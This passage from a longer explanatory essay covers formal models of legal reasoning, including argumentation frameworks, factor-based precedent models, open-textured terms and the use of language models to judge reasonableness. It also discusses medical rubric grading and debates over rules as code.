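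Cristani and colleagues had people encode several Italian laws this way, including the article on homicide, which sets a sentence of at least 21 years, or life if the killer used poison or planned the crime. In the test case, Mario buys arsenic and poisons his brother Alberto after years of abuse. One coder wrote a chain that starts with the duty not to kill and imposes the ordinary sentence if that duty is breached. The coder's further chains for poison and premeditation end in life imprisonment. Cristani and colleagues report that Mario must go to prison for life. But the rules as printed also yield the ordinary sentence, because no line gives the poison rule priority or makes the two sentences mutually exclusive.

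The encoding of the facts includes a larger assumption, a rule that there was premeditation if Mario bought arsenic and poisoned Alberto. Lawyers at a trial might argue about that for days, but the coder settled it in one line, and the program used that line to derive Mario's sentence.

### Arguments and counterarguments

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a more abstract way to model a dispute. His system ignores the content of the arguments and records only which argument attacks which. Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat with a broken boiler and the landlord sues for the rent.

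- A: The tenant owes nothing, because the landlord did not repair the boiler within a reasonable time.
- B: The landlord is not to blame for the delay, because the tenant turned the plumber away.
- C: The tenant was entitled to turn the plumber away, because the plumber came without notice.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. The grounded extension is the set of arguments that even a very cautious judge should accept. A program computes it in rounds.

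1. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, which is only C.
2. It accepts every argument whose attackers are all under attack from an accepted argument. A's only attacker is B, and C attacks B, so the program adds A.
3. It repeats the second step and finds nothing new, so it stops with A and C.

In Dung's terms, a set of arguments S defends an argument if S attacks every argument that attacks it, and F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. Here F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C} and F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the grounded extension is {A, C}.

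Now suppose the landlord produces a text message announcing the plumber's visit, and the tenant says it never arrived. B and C then attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so none is accepted in the first round and the grounded extension is empty. This correctly describes the dispute, but the court still has to decide whether to believe the tenant.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as an argument and specify the attacks by hand. Structured systems such as ASPIC+ automate this step. Users enter premises and rules, both strict and defeasible, and the software builds the arguments and derives the attacks from their structure. An attack can target a premise (no plumber ever came), support the opposite conclusion to that of a defeasible rule, or target the step from premise to conclusion (the tenant did turn a plumber away, but one who had come to fix the sink). Preferences between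 rules or premises determine which attacks of the first two kinds succeed, and Dung's method then selects the winning arguments. A lawyer who disagrees with the result can trace it back to a particular rule or piece of testimony.

### Precedents as sets of factors

Rules often contain terms that they don't define, and lawyers then turn to earlier decisions. The best-known programs for this kind of reasoning deal with American trade-secrets law, in which a company sues someone for misusing its confidential information. HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987, and its successor CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases, describe each dispute by its factors. A factor is a recurring pattern of fact that favours one side. CATO has 26 of them, 13 for each side, according to the list that Zhang and Ashley (2026) give in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*

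In the Yokana case, for example, a former employee of the plaintiff had brought development materials to the defendant, which favours the plaintiff. But the plaintiff had disclosed information to outsiders and the product could be reverse-engineered, and both facts favour the defendant. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) encodes the whole case as these three factors plus the outcome, a win for the defendant.

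The moves in a CATO debate have exact definitions, which Prakken summarizes in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. The plaintiff can cite any precedent won by a plaintiff that shares at least one pro-plaintiff factor with the current case. The defendant can answer with a counterexample, which is a citable precedent with the opposite outcome. The defendant can also distinguish the precedent by pointing to a pro-defendant factor present only in the current case or a pro-plaintiff factor present only in the precedent. HYPO and CATO generated such debates but did not calculate who should win.

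### When a precedent forces the outcome

The philosopher John Horty's reason model, the subject of the opening chapters of his *The logic of precedent* (2025), defines when a precedent forces the outcome of a new case. The model describes a precedent by its factors, its outcome and the court's reason, which consists of the factors favoring the winning side that the court considered sufficient. By deciding as it did, the court ranked this reason above all the losing side's factors taken together. The precedent therefore forces the same outcome in any new case that contains every factor in the reason and no factors favoring the losing side beyond those in the precedent.

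- Every factor in the winning reason is present in the new case.
- The losing side has no factor in the new case that it lacked in the precedent.

A precedent forces the same side to win a new case if R ⊆ F and N ⊆ L, where R is the winning reason in the precedent, L is the set of factors that favoured the losing side there, F is the set of all factors in the new case, and N is the set of factors in F that favour the side that lost the precedent. Horty himself defines a decision as forced when the opposite decision would make the body of precedents inconsistent. Prakken proved that the two definitions agree as long as the existing precedents are consistent with one another.

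The precedent in the following example comes from Prakken, and the new cases are variations on it.

| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Defendant deceived plaintiff; plaintiff took security measures | Information available elsewhere; plaintiff had told outsiders | Plaintiff won because of the deception |
| Case 1 | Defendant deceived plaintiff | Plaintiff had told outsiders | Plaintiff must win |
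| Case 2 | Defendant deceived plaintiff; plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff had told outsiders; product can be reverse-engineered | Open |

In case 1, the plaintiff took no security measures, but the earlier court did not rely on such measures in its decision. The deception is present and no new factors favor the defendant, so the precedent applies. Under Horty's alternative, the result model, a precedent applies only if all the factors that favored the earlier winner are present, whatever reason the court gave. Case 1 lacks the security measures, so the precedent would not decide it under that model.

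Case 2 is open under both models because the defendant has a new factor, so the court may follow the precedent or distinguish it. If it finds for the defendant, its reason must include the fact that the product can be reverse-engineered. It cannot say that telling outsiders outweighs the deception, because the earlier court gave the deception more weight.

Suppose the court does find for the defendant, on the ground that the product can be reverse-engineered. This decision then constrains later courts too. If the next plaintiff can show deception but no security measures, and the product can be reverse-engineered, the defendant must win.

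All of this is set comparison, which a program can do without error on thousands of precedents. A program can also search for past decisions that conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) includes a trade-secrets example in which one defendant wins despite having fewer factors in its favour, and more against it, than a defendant who lost.

### Hierarchies of factors

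One objection to these models is that they rarely determine the outcome of a new case. With 26 factors there are 2²⁶ (about 67 million) possible cases, so a lawyer can nearly always find some factor that distinguishes a precedent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) instead applies precedents to one issue at a time, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret, so a new factor that concerns a different issue can't be used to distinguish the precedent. In the paper's tree of issues and factors, no point has more than five branches directly below it, so each has at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations to settle. Fewer than 150 well-chosen precedents would settle the entire tree, provided that factors under one issue never affect another issue.

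CATO arranged its factors in a hierarchy, and researchers at the University of Liverpool developed this idea into ANGELIC, a general method for building legal programs. *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* (2016) shows how to attach an acceptance condition to each point in CATO's hierarchy, stating how the answer at that point depends on the answers directly below. At the top, the outcome follows from the issues by ordinary logic. Further down, rules ranked by precedent derive the issues from the factors. The user supplies the answers at the bottom. The resulting structure is called an abstract dialectical framework. It generalizes Dung's system, because a condition can express support or any other logical connection as well as attack. If the law changes, a programmer can often update one condition without changing the others.

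### How well the Article 6 model matches the court

In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) used ANGELIC to model the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They read 30 judgments that they had not used before, entered the factors by hand and ran the program. It agreed with the European Court of Human Rights in 29 of them, including all 15 in which the court had found no violation. They report an accuracy of 97 percent across these cases and ten more from the evaluation of an earlier version.

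The program got one case wrong, *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, because the researchers had entered a single factor incorrectly. When that factor is corrected, the program gives the court's answer. The researchers could find the mistake because the program prints its reasoning.

Collenette and colleagues compare their result with a machine-learning system that predicted 84 percent of 80 Article 6 cases correctly. They also report on JURI Says, a program that predicts the court's decisions as new cases come in. Its accuracy was originally between about 70 and 85 percent, the usual range for such systems, but by 2022 its accuracy over its whole period of operation had fallen to 59.1 percent.

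The comparison favours the hand-built model. Collenette and colleagues took their factors from published judgments, which the court writes after deciding and in order to justify the decision. They object to most other prediction systems for getting their facts from the same source. Someone who reads that the court found the proceedings too long, and then enters "too long", has copied part of the answer. The 97 percent therefore measures how well the model derives the verdict from the court's findings, and is weak evidence of how well anyone could have predicted the verdict beforehand. The sample is also small, and a score of 29 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 83 percent.

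Even so, the result is good evidence for the narrower claim that, if people supply the right factors, a fairly small set of explicit rules can reproduce nearly all the court's decisions on Article 6. That article is well suited to such rules, though, because much of it concerns procedure.

### Who finds the factors?

Accuracy drops when software does factor ascription, which means deciding which factors are present in a case. In the first system to combine automatic ascription with a logical model of the law, the model scored over 90 percent when people entered the factors but below 70 percent when software ascribed them, as Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon recount in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*. They add that language technology has improved enormously since then.

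People do not always agree on the factors either. In *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), the same group trained 27 final-year law students for two hours and had them label 695 cases over the next four evenings. The students marked which of 23 issues and intermediate factors were relevant to each case, and whether the case satisfied them. The full model also has 34 more detailed factors at the bottom, where the program's reasoning starts. The students did not label these, because a pilot study had shown that they were too much to keep in mind.

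The students agreed on 89.9 percent of the labels, but Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.574. These figures imply that the students would have agreed on roughly 76 percent of the labels by chance, probably because most factors are irrelevant to most cases. Students who had taken a course on the Convention did only slightly better, at 0.597 compared with 0.583 for the others.

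A kappa of 0.574 is respectable for this many raters and categories. But the students were reading the part of the judgment that explains the court's reasoning, which a lawyer advising a client before the trial would not have. The judges had therefore already done much of the ascription for the students.

A second experiment, reported in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), removed that help. It gave 41 students only the facts of Article 6 cases and asked whether the court had found a violation. The students were right 51 percent of the time, but would have scored 60 percent by always answering "violation". Neither legal training nor a copy of the Article 6 model made a significant difference. The participants were students and had to predict verdicts rather than label factors, so experienced human-rights lawyers might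 do much better. But the result suggests that a correct model of the law does little to help people who can't tell which of its factors are present in a case.

Language models have learned something about factors. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers to detect each of CATO's 26 factors from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a passage. They did this for three small open models and tested the classifiers on passages not used to train them. The classifiers scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

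But the test was much easier than legal work. A language model wrote the passages, which were two to four sentences long, and the researchers kept a passage only if other models confirmed the intended factor. This removed the doubtful cases that lawyers argue about. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words also scored almost perfectly. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and propose testing next on full court opinions and on passages in which the legal facts change but the wording hardly does.

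They also looked for single features inside the models that respond to one factor. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best one for both "the product can be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it". These are different legal factors, since the first concerns what anyone could have done and the second concerns what this defendant did.

Models can make mistakes even when they are given the factors. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (2025) tested GPT-4o and three other models on writing a plaintiff's argument, the defendant's reply and a rebuttal. In some scenarios, the cases gave no basis for an argument, and the correct response was to stop. The models sometimes invented factors or assigned them to the wrong case. They did so less often, and stopped more reliably, when one copy of the model analysed the factors and another revised the argument.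 Current models are considerably stronger than those four. A program could also catch invented factors by comparing the argument with the supplied list, though it could not catch errors in the list itself.

A correct verdict also does not show that a system found the right reasons. In *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques* (2026), legal experts reviewed the passages that software had selected as the basis for predicted outcomes under Articles 6 and 8, and disagreed with the selections.

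None of these experiments measures how well today's best models ascribe factors from a complete case file in which the parties dispute the facts. The models may match experienced lawyers at this task. That would be a strong empirical result, but a program still could not verify the ascriptions, because there would be no independent statement of which descriptions count as adequate security measures. The hospital's neural network likewise did not provide a specification of frailty.

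### Silence and degrees

Part of the difficulty is that factors are yes-or-no. If a case description doesn't mention any disclosure to outsiders, there may have been none, or the court may have had no information about it. Prakken shows that the result model cannot distinguish these possibilities. The reason model can, but then the programmer has to decide for each factor whether its absence helps the other side. The absence of security measures plainly helps the defendant but, as Mullins (2026) notes in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, the absence of bribery by the defendant does not.

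Factors also hide differences of degree. *ANGELIC Secrets*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, points out that in earlier programs every factor favoured its side with the same force. The programs treated a company that had told two people its secret the same as one that had told two hundred. HYPO had already used dimensions, which are factors with a range of values, and later researchers have added them to formal models of precedent.

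Prakken illustrates this with a question of tax residence. Suppose a taxpayer lived abroad for 30 months and earned 60 percent of their income there. The court holds that their tax residence changed, and adds that 12 months would have been enough at that percentage. The next taxpayer spent 24 months abroad and earned 75 percent of their income there. A program that compared only the facts of the two cases would leave the second one open, because 24 months is less than 30. If it used the court's 12-month threshold, it would have to find that the second taxpayer's residence also changed, since 24 is more than 12 and 75 is more than 60. The precedent would not settle the case of a third taxpayer who spent nine months abroad.

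Thresholds can help with ascription too. An American court held in the Technicon case that a trade secret was not "readily ascertainable" because more than 2,000 hours of work had still not produced a fully working copy. A program could apply that ruling to a later case in which copying took 3,000 hours. If another court held that 50 hours made a secret readily ascertainable, the two rulings would settle cases below 50 hours and above 2,000, but not the many possible cases in between.

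Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, suggest handling a case that falls between precedents by asking which of the two nearest it resembles more. A program could calculate that 700 hours is closer to 50 than to 2,000. But a court might care more about whether an expert or a student spent the 700 hours, which the number doesn't show.

### New factors and overruled precedents

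Every model described so far begins with a fixed list of factors, but courts sometimes add new ones. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed police to search a car without a warrant, partly because a car can be driven away before a judge has issued one. A program built on earlier search cases would have had no factor for this mobility. It could not have derived the factor from the precedents, though it could have applied it consistently once programmers had added it.

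New situations then raise questions of analogy. A motor home, for example, has wheels, and people live in it. Somebody has to decide whether it is more like a car or a house before the reason model can compare it with earlier cases. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argued in 2019 that such analogies depend on common-sense knowledge of the world, and that machines would probably remain unable to draw them in novel situations. That prediction is out of date, since language models readily produce analogies for both sides. But the dependence on common sense still matters for verification, because a checker can confirm that the outcome follows if the motor home counts as a car, but no formal rule establishes that it does.

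Courts can also change the precedent. The reason model takes the facts and the reason of each past case as given, but Mullins describes how judges reinterpret them. In his example, an airline refuses to let a passenger bring a pet crocodile on board, and wins because the animal is a safety risk, even though it is on a leash or in a cage. A second passenger has a dog that also poses a risk and is also on a leash, but this passenger wins because the dog is an assistance animal. The second court has used a new factor to distinguish the crocodile case, as the model allows.

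A third passenger brings an assistance dog without a leash. The only reason the court gave in the second case was that the dog was an assistance animal, so under the model the third passenger must win. A court that wants to rule against the passenger may say that the second case was really about an assistance animal on a leash. The dog in that case was on a leash, but the earlier court did not rely on that fact.

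Mullins formalizes this practice. The new reason must contain every factor in the old one, and may add only factors that were present in the precedent and favoured the winner. Such a rereading never makes a consistent set of precedents inconsistent. But if courts may reread precedents without limit, they can keep adding factors until the reason includes everything that favoured the winner. The reason model would then become equivalent to the result model, and the reason the original court stated would no longer bind later courts.

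Horty regards this move as overruling the precedent by implication and does not accept it as distinguishing. Mullins calls it a constrained form of overruling and looks for further limits that would keep the two models distinct in practice. A program could already list every narrower reading that the definitions permit. The dog case has exactly one, which adds the leash. Whether the court should adopt it depends on how the court weighs other passengers' safety against the interests of people who rely on assistance animals, and the precedents in the example do not settle that.

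## What happens to terms such as "reasonable" and "serious"?

A precedent settles cases that resemble it closely enough, but terms such as "reasonable" and "serious" also have to apply to cases that no court has seen. A programmer can ask a person to judge whether such a term applies, replace the term with a number, turn it into a list of considerations, or leave the decision to a panel or a language model. Each option has drawbacks, which depend partly on why the term is open-ended.

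### Vehicles in the park

The phrase "open texture" comes from Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian mathematician and philosopher. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* traces it to Waismann's 1945 paper *Verifiability* and to his German expression for the porosity of concepts. Waismann was writing about empirical words, not law. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarizes his view that no set of rules can fix how to apply such a word in every possible situation, because people cannot imagine them all. Waismann's example was an animal that looked and behaved like a cat and then grew to a gigantic size. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether it is still a cat, since nobody has ever needed to decide.

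The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how Hart used it in a 1958 debate to argue that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. An ordinary car is in the core, while roller skates and toy cars are in the penumbra, where Hart thought judges have to exercise discretion.

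Lon Fuller replied to H. L. A. Hart that the words of a rule never decide a case on their own, even in clear cases. He considered a rule banning vehicles from a park, and asked whether it would stop local people from mounting a working military truck there as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but most readers hesitate to say that the rule forbids the memorial, because they think about what the rule is for. A programmer could write that purpose into the rule by banning only vehicles that disturb the park's quiet or endanger visitors, but "disturb" and "endanger" are also open to interpretation.

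Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases have right answers, and that the law contains principles as well as rules. He often cited an 1889 New York case in which a grandson murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court denied him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Mireille Hildebrandt, who leads COHUBICOL, stressed in a 2022 keynote that the "integrity" Dworkin looked for in the law as a whole is not the same as logical consistency.

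Even if Dworkin is right that there is a correct answer about every landlord's delay, people may not be able to write a formula for those answers in advance. Heydari and Leowald point out that people may still be able to formalize a rule whose content depends on judges' moral and political theories. That is true once the judges have settled the content, but the programmer has to wait for them and revise the formula when a new case shows that it was incomplete.

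### Why a term is open

An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, while a vague term has one meaning without a precise boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives "harmful" as an example of ambiguity, since the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational, and "tall" as an example of vagueness, since no particular height makes a person tall. A term can be both. Even after a programmer has decided that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, it is still unclear how upset somebody has to be to count as harmed.

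A program can handle ambiguity well once somebody with authority has picked a meaning. Hildebrandt's example is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One article presumes that reusing personal data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which an organization collected the data. Another lists five criteria for judging whether a new purpose is compatible. The text leaves open whether the criteria can override the presumption. A programmer could encode either reading in minutes, but only the EU's Court of Justice can finally decide between them, and it must wait for a suitable case. Hildebrandt adds that the law might never have passed if its negotiators had been forced to settle every such question.

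A vague term has borderline cases whichever meaning we choose for it. A programmer could specify that a one-hour boiler failure in July is not serious and that one lasting all of January is, and leave the cases in between for a person to decide. This is useful, though people will also disagree about where the clear cases end.

Legislatures sometimes leave a term open on purpose so that a judge, a jury or an official can decide with the facts in front of them. A program that replaces "reasonable" with a number may give sensible answers and still be wrong about the law, because the legislature left the decision to someone else. A programmer can, however, specify exactly who decides and what follows from each possible decision.

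Unforeseen cases, the ones that interested Waismann, are the hardest to specify because nobody can list them. A program can't reliably detect them either. If a delivery robot enters the park and the form has a single box for "vehicle", whoever fills in the form decides whether the robot counts as a vehicle before the program runs.

### Asking a person

The simplest way to encode an open term such as "reasonable" is to leave the judgment to a person and take their answer as an input. The Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) of Jersey's legislative drafting office treats a provision that calls for discretion as "just another input point". In its example, a defendant learns from the program that the jury will acquit if it accepts that the force used was reasonable and convict otherwise, but the program doesn't predict what the jury will decide.

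Asking the user whether a term such as "reasonable" applies has the main advantage of adding nothing to the law. But a proof about the program then covers only the connections between the answers. The user may also be the wrong person to ask. A tenant who wants to leave is not an impartial judge of whether the landlord took too long, and a court may later disagree.

Words that don't seem vague can also require input judgments. CRLP notes that whenever legislation leaves an ordinary word undefined, somebody has to judge whether a fact fits it.

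### Drawing the line at 10 percent

A threshold removes the need for judgment. Section 40 of Australia's Copyright Act, which the coders in the defeasible deontic logic experiment also had to encode, has both a threshold and an open standard. It allows "fair dealing" with a work for research or study. AustLII's *Copyright Act 1968* (1968) treats copying no more than a "reasonable portion" as fair. For a published edition of at least 10 pages, a reasonable portion is 10 percent of the pages or, if the work has chapters, a single chapter. The Queensland Law Handbook's February 2026 summary gives the same two amounts and adds that the greater one applies.

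For printed books, the rule looks roughly like this.

```
IF    the copy is for research or study                  (J)
AND   the published edition has at least 10 pages
AND   the copied part is at most 10% of the pages, or one chapter
AND   the reader has not already copied another part under this rule
THEN  the copying is fair
```

The last condition stops a reader from copying a whole book 10 percent at a time. Everything here except the purpose of the copying can be checked by counting and keeping records.

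Any such line will permit some acts that the rule is meant to prevent and forbid others that it is not. A reader may copy 150 pages from a 300-page book with two equal chapters, which could easily cost the publisher a sale. But a reader who copies 21 pages from a 200-page book that has no chapters and has been out of print for decades is one page over the limit, even though the copy probably harms nobody.

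Under the Act, copying within the limit is always fair, even if it would fail the general test, whereas contrary evidence can defeat California's 30-day presumption about repairs. Copying above the limit can still be fair under the general test, so a programmer who encoded "more than 10 percent" as "infringement" would create a prohibition that the Act does not contain.

Changing a fixed limit reduces one type of mistake and increases the other. Suppose a programmer replaced "a reasonable time" for repairs with 30 days. That limit is too long for a broken boiler in January and too short for a roof that needs specially made tiles. A limit of 10 days would help the tenant with the boiler but make things worse for the landlord with the roof. Separate limits for different kinds of repair would reduce both types of mistake, but somebody would have to write and maintain them, and the list would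 never include every defect.

### Weighing a list

Section 40's general test requires a court to consider five matters: the purpose and character of the copying, the nature of the work, whether the reader could get the work within a reasonable time at an ordinary price, the effect on the market, and how much the reader copied and how substantial that part was. One of the five itself contains the word "reasonable". The list is also not exhaustive, because under the Act the relevant matters only "include" these five.

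A programmer has to supply weights before a computer can apply the test. Suppose a student copies 60 pages of a 200-page book that is out of print, and the programmer scores each consideration +1 if it favors the student, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if it is neutral. The purpose and the lack of copies for sale each get +1, the amount gets −1, and the other two considerations get 0. With equal weights the total is +1, so the copying is fair. If the amount counts three times as much as each other consideration, the total is −1 and the copying is unfair. The Act gives no weights, so verifying the arithmetic would not show which answer is right.

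Adding up scores also assumes that each consideration has the same weight in every case. A court might give the lack of copies for sale great weight when the copying is extensive and almost none when it is slight. The reason model of precedent avoids numerical weights by using past decisions to rank the considerations, but it leaves many cases undecided.

Heydari and Leowald suggest verifying the structure of such reasoning instead. A checker could confirm that an argument addresses all the required factors in the right order, and that each step follows from the ones before. This would catch a judgment that omitted the effect on the market, but not one that gave that effect far too much weight.

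### Panels and language models

Courts already delegate some open terms to juries. At a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the best way to settle disputes about a word's ordinary meaning might be to ask 100 ordinary speakers of English. But surveys are slow and expensive. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate of $65,000 for each survey by the US government. Someone also has to decide what to do if respondents split 55 to 45.

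Language models are much cheaper, and judges have begun to consult them. In *Snell*, an insurance case about a trampoline sunk into a family's garden, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing it was "landscaping". He reasoned that models train on such a wide range of text that they can show how ordinary people use words.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 short insurance disputes that more than 1,300 Americans had already judged. The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine phrasings with equivalent meanings, such as "is John covered, yes or no?" and "is John not covered, yes or no?" The verdict stayed the same under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. When asked the plainest question, three models each gave a single answer, either "covered" or "not covered",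 to every dispute. GPT-4 came closest to the human majority, matching it in 83 percent of disputes after the researchers adjusted its cut-off using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent.

The test was harsh in some ways. One of the nine phrasings asked whether the model disagreed that John was not covered, a double negative that is hard for people too, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found instability even without rephrasing. They gave 500 hard questions drawn from real cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, with randomness set to zero. The models sometimes named a different winner when given the same question again.

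All these models are now old. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that the strongest commercial models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones, though they still sometimes give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions.

A model can give a stable answer that differs from what people think. For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) surveyed 500 people on 25 quantities, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. The researchers then asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable amount, 20 times each. They conclude that the models broadly track human judgments. On two questions, about construction delays and a coworker's inappropriate comments, none of their three statistical tests found a difference.

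The table shows some of the larger gaps.

| What is reasonable? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

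Patel and colleagues write that the models' typical answer is never wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with answers of 10 days and 90 days. They also note that the gaps tend to favor governments and companies, but they did not choose the questions to test for this.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's did. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard as if it were a rule. A program that relied on those models would in effect contain a 24-hour threshold that no legislature had enacted. The prompts probably made the answers more uniform, since they called for a number without reasoning and included no facts about the tenant or the repair.

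Arbel's results are more favorable. He used models to repeat three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, starting a fresh session for each answer so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The models' judgments, like those of the human subjects, depended more on whether a precaution was common practice than on whether its benefits exceeded its costs, although legal textbooks teach the reverse. The models were better at identifying which factors affect people's judgments than at estimating how large the effects are, which fits the gaps in the table. Arbel recommends using models as a sort of dictionary of reasonableness that a judge can consult and overrule.

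Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that even a perfectly accurate model would not solve the problem in *Snell*, because "landscaping" has several defensible meanings. A judge who chooses one has to give reasons that the losing side can attack on appeal, whereas a model that only answers "yes" makes the choice look like a fact about English.

They also describe a better use of unstable answers. In one system for moderating online content, a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case, and the system sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ. A programmer could specify this procedure exactly and prove that the software follows it, but the proof would not show that the unanimous verdicts were correct. The procedure could also leave most cases for people to decide. If Purushothama and colleagues had required GPT-4 to give the same answer under all nine phrasings, people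 would have had to decide 133 of the 138 disputes. Requiring only eight matching answers would still have left them 70.

### Rubrics for medical answers

Medical benchmarks use a list of weighted criteria and delegate to a model the judgment of whether each is met. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores a model's replies in thousands of realistic health conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes its rubrics, in which each criterion has a positive or negative number of points and a grader model marks it as met or not met. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points.

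Even when a rubric's arithmetic is exact, the score can depend on how a grader interprets a term such as "emergency care". Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted. If a reply says only, "You should probably get this looked at today," a grader who counts that as advice to seek emergency care gives it 10/15, or 0.67, while one who doesn't gives it 0.

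Physicians often disagree about such readings. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, had two physicians grade the same 911 criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.512, about the same as in the invented frailty example. Their scores for a whole case differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks.

Studies of model graders usually report a different measure, balanced (or macro) F1. For a label such as "met", F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" marks that are correct with the share of the criteria actually met that the grader marked "met". Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and a perfect score is 1.

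| Comparison | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Two Japanese physicians | 0.756 |
| Physicians on 52 English cases, with one another | 0.728 |
| Model graders on the same 52 cases, with those physicians | 0.667–0.674 |
| GPT-4.1 with physicians, in HealthBench's original evaluation | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1 with physicians, repeated on 3,000 graded replies | 0.707 |

The first three rows come from *JHealthBench-L* and the last two from *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's grader to evaluate Google's AI summaries of medical information. On the English cases, the models agreed with physicians slightly less than the physicians agreed with one another. The last two rows match closely, which shows that GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians is repeatable but doesn't show that its verdicts are right.

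The choice of grader can also shift every score in the same direction. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared GPT-5.1 and a judge model aligned with physicians' labels as graders. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for each of the 11 models tested. A hospital that required a minimum score before using a medical model might therefore accept the model with one grader and reject it with the other.

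More detailed rubrics help only up to a point. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that defining a criterion can remove its ambiguity but still leave borderline cases, which the grader must mark as either "met" or "not met". A rubric does let two physicians who disagree see which criterion they judged differently.

### Does code freeze the law?

Some legal scholars have objections to code-driven law that better models and rubrics would not resolve. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, accepts that people can formalize any rule. He worries about who chooses the interpretation and when. A court interprets a statute after hearing a particular case, and the parties can argue about what the statute means. A programmer chooses an interpretation in advance, and the software then applies it immediately to people who may not know anybody made a choice.

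Diver cites a report by the Child Poverty Action Group on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The group found that the rules in the software differed from the legislation in places. The system also did not let staff use workarounds, such as accepting a claim early when fairness required it. The group thought that more careful design could have avoided some of these problems.

Hildebrandt argues that a government agency should not settle the meaning of a law by publishing code, because in a constitutional democracy the legislature makes the law and independent courts have the last word on its meaning. She also asks whether every unintended ambiguity is a defect, since some ambiguity may help the law adapt.

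Pasquale (2019) argues in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that a legitimate legal decision needs an explanation in ordinary language from a person who takes responsibility for it. His example of pure automation is a traffic camera that fines a driver and takes the money from the driver's bank account, with no appeal. He doesn't object to all automation, and thinks a chatbot that issues fishing licenses makes sense.

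Matthew Waddington, who leads CRLP, defends a version of rules as code that avoids much of this criticism. His team encodes only how the conditions in a draft law connect through "if", "and", "or" and "not", and publishes the result as an explanation with no legal force. Government departments, regulators and businesses can each add their interpretations in separate layers. A bank's software for vetting customers, for example, could combine the drafting office's logic with the regulator's guidance and the bank's own procedures. Layers further from the enacted text are easier to challenge in court.

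Diver largely accepts this use. He thinks that checking the logic of a draft can prevent mistakes that would otherwise end in litigation, and that the text that courts interpret remains unchanged. He and Waddington mainly disagree with people who would treat the code as the law.

Because of Waddington's caution, the code doesn't cover a person's full legal position. It leaves out case law and general defenses such as duress, so it can show what an Act provides on its face but not whether a particular defendant is guilty, which is what most people who use a legal program want to know.

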